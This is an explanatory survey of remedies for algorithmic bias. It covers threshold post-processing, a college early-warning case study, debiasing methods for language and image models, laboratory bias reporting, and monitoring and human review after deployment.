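In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that two errors had distorted comparisons between post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's outputs, and more complex methods. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, some of which were more accurate to begin with. They had also required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave a small gap. Researchers had long assumed that the more complex methods would do better, and the 2018 tests of the reductions method had seemed to support this.

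To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt used a procedure they call unprocessing. It takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and finds the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. To correct the second error, they calculated the best cut-offs for each size of gap. They then compared the methods as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on a dataset, with 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method.
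2. Unprocess all the models and select the most accurate one.
3. Adjust that model's group cut-offs to allow gaps of different sizes, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

In one study, researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error, whatever gap between groups they allowed. Adjustment was also quick, whereas one version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. In one example, allowing a five-point gap removed the need for random decisions.

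The training methods can still be useful despite these results. In three of the five main tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that had used a fairness method before or during training. Reductions also keeps its advantage when a new applicant's group is unknown. The datasets were all large tables, so the results may not hold for images or text. Cruz and Hardt judged every method against recorded labels, so their comparison is of little use when those labels are biased.

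An earlier theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If $\hat{Y}$ is the decision obtained by adjusting a model's scores and $Y^*$ is the best possible decision under equalized odds, then

$$\text{loss}(\hat{Y})\le\text{loss}(Y^*)+2\sqrt{2}\,d$$

Here $d$ measures how far the model's scores are from the best possible scores. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of people who pass under the two sets of scores, with qualified and unqualified people in each group counted separately. If $d$ is 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.028 above the minimum, for losses between 0 and 1. Standard methods probably come close to the best possible scores on large tables.

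*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a proof that post-processing does as well as changing the training if the original model is suitably multicalibrated. It also cites constructed examples in which post-processing does worse. Combining the two approaches seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models to a set level of fairness on two tabular datasets, then adjusted their outputs. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

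### A college that can change only the outputs

Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to study what a college can do about bias in such a system. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as if they could not inspect or retrain it.

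In this study, a "positive" is a prediction that a student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list. A false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time unnecessarily.

The researchers first recalibrated the scores separately for domestic and international students. This widened the gap in false positive rates between them from 3.9 to 12.5 percentage points. They then applied six methods, some of which they had to simplify or adapt:

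- GetFair searches for one new cut-off for everyone.
- Decoupled classifiers convert scores into predictions with a separate small model for each group.
- Reject option classification changes predictions for students who score between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Modification with bias scores flips uncertain predictions when a student's score is typical of a particular group.
- Bias mitigation post-processing uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces some of the most affected predictions.
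- Group-balanced conformal prediction, as adapted here, sets group cut-offs so that about half of each group is predicted to succeed.

Each method was applied separately for age, gender and residency (domestic or international). The table shows how many of the 42,138 test predictions changed, and the gaps that remained between domestic and international students after the adjustment for residency.

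| Method | Changed for age | Changed for gender | Changed for residency | True positive gap, residency | False positive gap, residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration only | – | – | – | 6.0 points | 12.5 points |
| GetFair | 1,189 | 942 | 942 | 3.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Decoupled classifiers | 23 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Reject option | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 | 10.0 points | 19.8 points |
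| Modification with bias scores | 0 | 4,842 | 76 | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | 86 | 0 | 706 | 6.9 points | 33.5 points |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 | 12.9 points | 7.7 points |

Two methods changed no predictions for gender. GetFair roughly halved both residency gaps, but it did so by making results worse for domestic students. The system missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8%, and still missed about 56% of struggling international students.

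Modification with bias scores reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 3.5 points to 0.3. But the system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on the college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

Group-balanced conformal prediction brought the groups' rates of predicted success close together, but it flagged about half of all students for help because the researchers chose a shared target of 50%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The system had previously predicted success for about 82% of students, so a target near that level would have changed far fewer predictions.

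As implemented in the study, reject option classification and bias mitigation post-processing both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods widened that gap. When applied to residency, bias mitigation post-processing changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students who were missed rose from 56% to 77%.

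When grouped by gender, the smallest group was 42 students whose gender was unknown, including students with non-binary identities. The same rule, reject option classification, moved four of them off the at-risk list, three of whom did not go on to succeed, and moved 1,684 men and women onto it.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation post-processing changed no predictions. Reject option classification now favoured domestic students. It reduced the residency gaps to 0.9 points for true positives and 3.7 points for false positives, smaller than any in the table. It missed more struggling domestic students than before but fewer international ones, and flagged about as many students overall. The researchers caution that a low rate of predicted success does not prove that a group is disadvantaged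 either.

The study covers one college, and its model may behave differently from the vendor's. It also did not test choosing each group's cut-off directly to equalize error rates, which did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Its results are better evidence that a badly configured adjustment can do harm than that every adjustment will fail.

### Objections to changing only the outputs

Critics often object that adjusting outputs hides the cause of a bias. Once the dashboard shows equal rates, a college has less reason to ask why the model misses so many struggling students. The Ontario data, for instance, label students as unsuccessful whether they transferred, ran out of money or failed their courses, so no cut-off can separate those who need an adviser from those who need a grant. Separate cut-offs also mean that two students with the same score can get different treatment because of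 their group, which the law restricts in some settings.

The main reply is that changing a cut-off is cheap and a buyer can test the effect without the vendor's cooperation. Hardt and colleagues' method needs only aggregate statistics about scores, groups and outcomes, so it can also protect individual records. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, describes adjusted cut-offs as often appropriate when a vendor supplies a fixed model, but cautions that no single method suits every case. Until a buyer can replace the model, adjusting cut-offs and having staff review the outputs may be its only ways to reduce the harm.

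The objection is strongest when the labels are wrong or describe the wrong outcome, because the test of the new cut-offs is then unreliable too. If the labels are sound and one group's scores are only shifted, a new cut-off can fully correct the decisions. A buyer can also keep the cause visible by reporting the gaps before and after the adjustment. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose their training data and choice of features, allow regular audits, and give the buyer the right to have the model retrained.

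Trying a new cut-off can also help a buyer decide what to ask the vendor for. If lowering B's cut-off brings both error rates close to A's, B's scores were mostly shifted down, and the vendor may only need to recalibrate them. If the false positive rates still differ widely once the true positive rates are equal, the model ranks B's applicants poorly, and the vendor needs to look for better features, labels or data.

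## Remedies for models that generate text and images

The hiring company could replace its screener with a language model that reads each CV and decides whether to offer an interview. A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Remedies designed for models that score people only partly apply to language models and image generators.

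### Why earlier remedies transfer only in part

Correcting labels can't remove a stereotype from web text, because the label for each word is the next word, which accurately records what somebody wrote. The bias is a pattern across more pages than anyone could review. The output is a paragraph or a picture, so there is usually no single score with a threshold to adjust. The developer also can't check error rates for every use, because customers may use the same model for tasks as different as screening CVs and writing children's stories.

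*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how bias can enter when a language model recommends films, products or jobs. It can come from what the model learned in training, which is data bias. It can also come from the wording of the prompt, the order in which candidates appear, or the method that picks words from the model's probabilities. The company that deploys the model often controls these last three, so two companies can use the same model and get recommendations with different biases.

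Earlier methods do carry over when the task is narrow. If the hiring company lets the model answer only "yes" or "no", it has a classifier again and can compare acceptance rates. It can also submit each CV under names that suggest different groups, much as Isley and colleagues did with university applications, and measure a gap without knowing who is truly qualified. (This test detects only the effect of the name. It would miss a model that undervalues a kind of experience more common in group B.)

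The main remedies differ in what they change and who can use them.

| Remedy | What it changes | Access it needs | Bias it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and counterfactual data | Training text | The training data and the means to train | Data bias |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | The model's weights | The weights, or a vendor's training service | Data bias the model has already learned |
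| Instructions in the prompt | The input | Ordinary use | The model's behaviour in one use |
| Activation steering | Internal states while the model runs | The weights and the software that runs them | Reliance on group information, whatever its origin |
| Weight editing | A small part of the weights | The weights | Particular learned associations |

### Stereotyped content and unequal decisions

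A model that always writes about nurses as women causes representational harm, because it produces stereotyped content. Inviting fewer women than equally qualified men to interview is an allocative harm, because the decisions are unequal. A model can cause either harm without the other.

A model's stereotyped associations and its biased decisions can point in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that when language models made biased hiring decisions, the bias consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. A test that looks only for unfavourable stereotypes about Black people or women could miss this. Their remedy targets only decisions, so a model might still associate nurses with caregiving after it is applied.

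### Changing the training text

Developers filter training text by scoring each page with a classifier or a word list and deleting the pages that fail. This can remove openly hostile material. But deleting every page that mentions a religious group would also remove what the group's members write about themselves. This would replace one data bias with another, because the group would then be underrepresented.

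Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training sentence that mentions a group, changed to mention another group. If the data include "The nurse said she was tired", the method adds "The nurse said he was tired", so the word "nurse" no longer predicts "she" in that pair.

The method is well established for hate speech classifiers, which can learn to treat harmless words, such as the name of a religion, as signs of abuse. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025), developers either swap one group's term for another or use templates to put the terms into new harmless and abusive sentences. Swapping terms without regard to context can produce unrealistic text, such as a sentence about a man's pregnancy, and introduce new bias.

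Karri and Mallireddy's word swaps worked well for a classifier of short sentences about professions. This is weak evidence that they would work for a model trained on much of the web, where a whole story may convey a stereotype without containing any word that a program could swap.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, so a developer can use counterfactual pairs without starting again. Preference training uses comparisons between answers:

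1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, or another model with written principles, picks the better answer.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that gets picked.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a limit on how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

In the standard version, scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$ correspond to the following probability that a rater picks the first answer:

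$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Label bias can return at the second step. Suppose raters compare two reference letters for a woman that differ in one word, and 60% prefer the letter with "caring" to the one with "brilliant". The reward model learns to score the "caring" letter about 0.4 higher, and training then makes the language model more likely to use that word.

Preference training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) cites research in which this training increased implicit bias by making a model less aware of race. The model may avoid openly prejudiced statements but still associate groups with different words or jobs.

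### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests, and Karvonen and Marks examined whether they also work in realistic ones.

The researchers took 111 real CVs from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked each model to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and they averaged the results over all four. In some prompts, they added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In others, they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

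In the simple setting, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. When details about Meta were added, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, rose to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. A 9-point gap means that 1,000 CVs would get 90 more interviews under one set of names than under the other.

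Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The researchers also deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they suspected was causing the bias, but the gap stayed about the same size.

Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names isn't a complete remedy either, because some models favoured anonymous candidates in alumni networks at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

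These tests still left out much of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions, and newer models may respond differently. But the results give a company good reason to distrust an instruction it has tested only on a short, artificial prompt.

### Removing a concept's direction

Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, moving along the direction for gender changes activations typical of text about men into activations typical of text about women. Activation steering shifts the activations along such a direction while the model runs.

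Karvonen and Marks used a version that moves every candidate to a neutral point:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
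4. At every layer and for every piece of text, move the activations $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-\left(v\cdot u-b\right)u$$

Suppose a model represented each piece of text with only two numbers, its activations, and the first represented gender, averaging 4 for men and 2 for women. Setting the first number to the midpoint, 3, changes (4.5, 7) to (3, 7). A simpler method sets the first number to zero, giving (0, 7), which may be unlike anything the model normally produces. That method badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models.

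The researchers found the directions using artificial scenarios, then applied them to the real CVs. Gaps in the four open models fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The method also worked on the college affiliations, although those contained no names. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by no more than 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly in three models and more in the fourth.

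| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The method stops the model from using group information when it makes a decision, so nobody needs to know why the model favours a group. Because it blocks only that information, it can't correct other faults, such as giving too much weight to a qualification that few people in one group have. It also requires control over the model's internal states, so customers who can access a commercial model only through the vendor's service can't use it.

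### Side effects on other kinds of bias

Removing one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four remedies on ten fairly small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers targeted one type of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four types each time.

Two of the remedies removed a bias direction, one at a single layer and the other at the last five layers. The third was an instruction with examples of unbiased statements. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains a small additional network to calculate changes to one layer's weights. These changes are meant to make the model give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equal probability while keeping its predictions for unrelated sentences the same.

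The test was StereoSet, a benchmark that offers three continuations of a sentence. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation says that he speaks no English, another that he is a teacher with a degree, and the third is about dogs' tails. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score (LMS) is the percentage in which it gives a meaningful continuation a higher probability than the unrelated one. A combined score rewards both:

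$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If a remedy lowers the stereotype score to 55 and the language score to 80, the combined score is still 72, because the loss of coherence offsets the reduction in bias.

The remedies significantly improved the combined score for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases. They significantly worsened the combined score in 31.5% of the measurements of other biases. On average, targeting race lowered the combined score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2.

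| Remedy | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| Weight editing (BiasEdit) | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Direction removed at five layers | 42.5% |
| Direction removed at one layer | 35.0% |

Only weight editing did better than chance, since a remedy that moved the score at random would lower it in about half of the runs. That result may overstate its benefit, because BiasEdit, the weight-editing method, was trained on StereoSet examples. BiasEdit's effects also varied the most, and one run cut a language score by more than 20%.

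Some of the side effects are probably noise. Religion scores showed the largest swings, but StereoSet had only 78 examples about religion, so one changed answer moved the score by 1.3 points. Critics also dispute whether some of StereoSet's sentences describe harmful stereotypes. Still, a developer who measured only the targeted bias would miss any real damage elsewhere.

Shan and Mueller used the model Gemma-2-9B to study why these effects occur. They asked it to match names with races and genders, where group information is relevant, and to match 41 professions with races and genders, where it is not. They also asked it to match professions with levels of education. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into many separate features, and switched off the features that seemed to cause bias.

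They chose the features in two ways. Attribution finds those that most affect the model's answer, and correlation finds those that are active when a particular group appears. To measure bias, they compared the model's answers, $P$, with a reference distribution, $R$:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$. The reference was an equal share for each group for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. If a model labels a profession female 90% of the time, the gender measure is 0.37, and at 50% it is 0.

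In the education experiments, switching off the features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4% but increased education bias by 75.5%. Without the features that linked particular jobs to particular qualifications, the model began to give the most common answer, "Bachelor's degree", for almost every profession. Switching off the features chosen by correlation reduced education bias by about 31% and gender bias by 4% but raised race bias by 3%.

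These percentages are relative to each bias's starting level, so a large increase can be small in absolute terms. Other combinations worked better. Switching off features that linked names to race cut race bias in the professions task by 34.2% and made the model only 2.1% less accurate at recognising names. A developer can therefore sometimes remove a stereotype without removing the model's ability to recognise a group, but has to choose the features separately for each kind of bias.

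### Steering the inside or the output

Steering can succeed by an internal measure and still make a model's outputs less equal. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) introduced FairGap, a benchmark that measures both. The researchers gave language models a list of films, books or games that a person had liked and asked for ten recommendations. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in a statement such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

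The internal measure is the difference between the model's activations for the two versions, averaged over four depths in the network. The output measure compares the two lists of recommendations, giving more weight to the top places. It is 0 for identical lists and approaches 1 as they diverge. Across the six models tested, the two measures were only weakly related, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.22.

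Lu and colleagues then removed the gender direction from the five layers most sensitive to it. For film recommendations by Qwen3-32B, the internal difference fell 7.8-fold, but the output difference rose from 0.359 to 0.764. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, with the output difference rising from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. (The benchmark's steering results for other models are estimates, not measurements.)

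It is unclear how much of this increase is gender bias. Steering may have made the recommendations sensitive to any small change in the prompt. Comparing prompts that differ in an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite colour, would help to separate the two explanations. Ma, Chen and colleagues also note that different recommendations aren't necessarily unfair, since groups can have different tastes. In FairGap, however, both versions describe the same past choices, so different tastes are a weaker justification.

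These results may differ from the hiring results because of the method or the task. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint at every layer and measured a yes-or-no decision, whereas Lu and colleagues removed a direction at five layers and measured a ranked list of ten items. No experiment has yet tested these differences separately, so developers have to check the outputs of their own system.

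Another approach chooses the steering by its effect on the output from the start. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, calls this Direct Steering Optimization. The study mainly covers vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A blind user might ask such a model which person in a room is the doctor.

The test pictures showed a man and a woman. In some pairs, both had the same occupation, so an unbiased model should pick each equally often. For each occupation, the researchers measured the gap between the rates of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. A model that picks the man as the doctor 70% of the time has a gap of 40 points for doctors. The researchers then averaged the size of the gap over all occupations. Other pairs, in which only one person had the occupation in question, tested accuracy.

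The steering multiplies and shifts selected activations $h$:

$$h'=h+\lambda\left(a\odot h+b\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are lists of adjustments, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, from 0 to 1. Training uses rewards to find $a$ and $b$. An answer gets −1 if it is the kind, stereotyped or anti-stereotyped, that the model gives more often for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. With a 70% to 30% split, the average reward is −0.4, and it rises to zero as the split becomes equal. A penalty keeps most adjustments at zero, and limiting how much the model's output probabilities can change protects its other abilities.

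The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMMU is a general test of answering questions about images. The two standard steering methods use directions fixed in advance.

| Method | Average occupation gap | Accuracy on clear pairs | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 25.8% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 24.5% | 96.4% | 44.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 28.5% | 96.5% | 42.9% |
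| Inference-time intervention | 29.3% | 96.3% | 42.3% |
| DSO, strength 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% | 44.9% |
| DSO, full strength | 8.7% | 80.0% | 37.7% |

At low strength, DSO removed about 40% of the gap with little loss in performance. At full strength, it reduced the gap further, but the model misidentified one person in five when the answer was clear. DSO also had favourable results on four other vision-language models, though the loss in performance varied. Prompting was less reliable and raised the gap in Llama 3.2 11B from 30.2% to 39.2%.

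DSO was also effective on text, in a task where models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. In Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the gap from 60.4% to 5.9%. But it also made the model less useful, because the share of clear questions that got a "don't know" answer rose from 13.6% to 45.6%.

DSO needs only 600 training examples, but someone has to define the fair outcome for them. The study defined it for men and women in pictured or described occupations, so a team that wanted fair loan advice would need a new definition and new examples. The study did not compare DSO with fine-tuning on the same examples.

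### Image generators

An image generator converts the prompt into numbers, then builds a picture in steps from random noise. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the image. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on bias at each stage. The text component may link "doctor" mainly with men, the generator may exaggerate patterns in its training data, and compression may discard details such as some skin tones.

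One study in the review shows why it matters where the bias arises. When researchers asked an image generator for pictures of an engineer, about 10% showed women, compared with 25% in the training data. If the target is 50%, 25 points of the 40-point shortfall were already in the data and the other 15 arose later. Adding pictures of women engineers to the data addresses the first part, but the second would remain if the generator kept exaggerating whatever majority is in its data.

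The choice of target also changes the remedy. If a developer wanted to match a workforce that was 25% women, the data would already be right and only the exaggeration would need fixing. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend their choice between equal and real-world shares, and few say how closely a model's output should match the target.

Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's internals, so it can work even on a closed commercial system. A program detects a request for a person in some profession, picks a gender or ethnicity at random according to target shares, and adds it to the prompt before passing it to the generator. But this leaves the model's learned association between professions and gender or ethnicity in place, and a rule that ignores context will produce wrong results for some requests, such as one for a portrait of a particular historical group.

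Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. In one version, the developer generates a batch of images, estimates each group's share of the people shown, and adjusts a small set of added weights to bring those shares closer to the target. The estimates usually come from another model that predicts people's gender or race from their faces, so its errors carry over into training. Weight editing instead uses a direct calculation, without a long training run, to change how the generator responds to particular words.

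Two other methods act while the generator runs. Projection removes the gender direction from the numbers that represent "doctor", much as in a language model. Guidance checks the unfinished picture at each step and adjusts it towards the target group, which gives finer control but makes generation slower.

An image generator can show different groups equally often and still depict some of them poorly. Generators sometimes draw people from one group less accurately, or reverse roles, such as by showing a woman feeding a boy when the prompt asked for a boy feeding a woman. Counting the people in the pictures would not detect either error. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing image quality, faithfulness to the prompt and side effects, as well as each group's share of the people shown. No standard benchmark for remedies yet combines these tests.

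### What laboratories report

AI laboratories publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The bias sections of two Anthropic cards cover the same three tests: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Neither section has a separate part on remedies, and none of the tests concerns decisions such as hiring or lending.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reducing political bias by training the model to have character traits that help it treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. The company also built an automated test of how evenly models treat opposing views. Fortune (2025) reported scores on this test of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These scores don't measure the effect of the character training, which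 would require comparing the same model before and after it.

BBQ measures something closer to bias between groups. A typical question describes two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which one struggled with a phone. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that it's impossible to tell. Other versions supply the answer to test whether the model follows a stereotype instead.

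A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model will make fair hiring decisions. Each BBQ question presents two people together and usually states their groups, and "can't tell" is often the correct answer. A model that screens CVs sees one applicant at a time, may infer the group from a name or college, and has to answer yes or no. Training a model to decline ambiguous questions could therefore raise its BBQ score without changing whom it invites to interview.

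A single average can also hide biases that cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a model that picks men as both doctors and nurses. Picking men as doctors follows a stereotype and picking them as nurses contradicts one, so the overall stereotype score can be zero. This happened to some extent in their tests, where one standard steering method cut the overall stereotype gap in Gemma-3-12B from 18.3% to 8.2%, while the average gap within occupations rose from 26.5% to 30.9%.

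The hiring company would learn more from testing its own prompt than from a vendor's benchmark score. It could submit real CVs under different names, with the job description and selection rules it uses, and compare the interview rates between versions for each job. Since Karvonen and Marks found that one added instruction could bring a gap back, the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

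## Remedies for bias that arises in use

A screener that passes all the hiring company's tests can still treat groups A and B unfairly once recruiters start using it. The applicants may change, recruiters may follow the screener's mistakes, or its decisions may distort the data the company later uses to retrain it. If the company bought the screener, the vendor's average results across all its customers may hide a problem with one job. Retraining the screener doesn't remove any of these causes, so most remedies concern where and how people use it.

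### When the setting changes

A model can become biased in a new place even if nobody alters it. Suppose a screener accepts 90% of qualified applicants with strong CVs and 50% of those with average CVs, in both groups A and B. At head office, 80% of qualified applicants in each group have strong CVs, so the true positive rate is 82% for both. At a new branch, the figures for A are the same, but only 40% of B's qualified applicants have strong CVs, perhaps because local firms gave them fewer internships. B's true positive rate there is 66%, 16 percentage points lower than A's.

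The remedy is local validation, testing the system on the people it will serve before anyone relies on it. Fawkes and colleagues treat this as a bare minimum and note that someone must still choose which population to test on. A company could test a hiring tool on its own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. Its own applicants are easier to study, but if people from one group expect to be rejected and stop applying, the test will leave them out.

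Research on police patrols shows that findings about bias in one city may not hold in another. A 2016 simulation of drug crime in Oakland, California, found that predictive policing software would repeatedly send officers to poor and minority neighbourhoods. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol, a predictive system, and under hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. When the records covered all types of crime, both approaches tended to send a larger average share of officers to White neighbourhoods, so a city that relied on the Oakland result might have looked for the wrong bias.

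The ranking of the methods also changed during the simulation. The researchers tried eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. On the first day, PredPol led to the detection of the largest share of crimes in four settings. On the last day, a hot-spot method that used a year of records did best in six. One test before launch would have missed this change. (The simulation counted only crimes known to the police, so it could not show how either method treats areas where many crimes go unrecorded.)

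A company therefore needs to keep monitoring results by group after launch, but small groups make this slow. Suppose B's true positive rate is normally 80% and 50 qualified members of B apply each month. The standard error is about 6 points, so a rate of 70% in one month could be chance. After four months and 200 qualified applicants, the standard error is about 3 points, so a rate of 70% over the whole period is unlikely to be chance. The company may also have to wait months to learn who was qualified. Until then, it can watch each group's acceptance rate and mix of CVs for sudden changes.

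The company should also decide before launch when it would withdraw the system. For example, it could suspend the screener if B's true positive rate is more than five points below A's and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Setting the rule early makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. The company also needs a fallback, such as recruiters who screen applications without scores. Without one, it may keep a faulty system running.

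When a system is used for a purpose other than the one it was built for, the remedy must limit its use. If a court uses a reoffending score to set the length of a sentence, more evidence that the score predicts reoffending can't show that it is a good basis for punishment. Developers can list the decisions and populations for which they tested a system, and vendors can refuse to supply scores for anything else. A written warning is weaker because the person using the score may never read it.

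### Why adding a human reviewer is not enough

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this in hiring. It analysed 1,526 decisions, covering 16 occupations, by 528 online participants in the United States.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. A participant who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Participants made one decision without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The "moderate" bias was as strong as the average preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real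 language models, but it could favor either group. The table shows the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
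| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate biases almost exactly and resisted the severe ones only slightly. Distrusting the recommendations did not reliably protect them. Among people who rated the recommendations as poor quality, severe bias in favor of non-white candidates still cut the chance of choosing a white majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points.

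These participants had little time and no stake in the result. The candidates were also equally qualified, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Professional recruiters might do better, although participants' hiring experience did not help explain their decisions. Wilson and colleagues note that the evidence from earlier studies is mixed on whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's biases.

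Even a fair reviewer does little to reduce the screener's bias if they usually follow its recommendations. Suppose the screener recommends 50% of group A and 25% of group B, and the reviewer follows it 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the reviewer ignores it and accepts half of each group. The final acceptance rates are 50% for A and 27.5% for B, so review reduces the gap only from 25 points to 22.5.

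Reviewers also can't correct decisions they never see. If a recruiter reads only the applications that the screener recommends, every wrongly rejected applicant stays rejected. The company could regularly add a random sample of rejected applications to the recruiter's pile without marking them. This takes extra time, but it gives the recruiter a chance to find mistakes and lets the company estimate how many there are.

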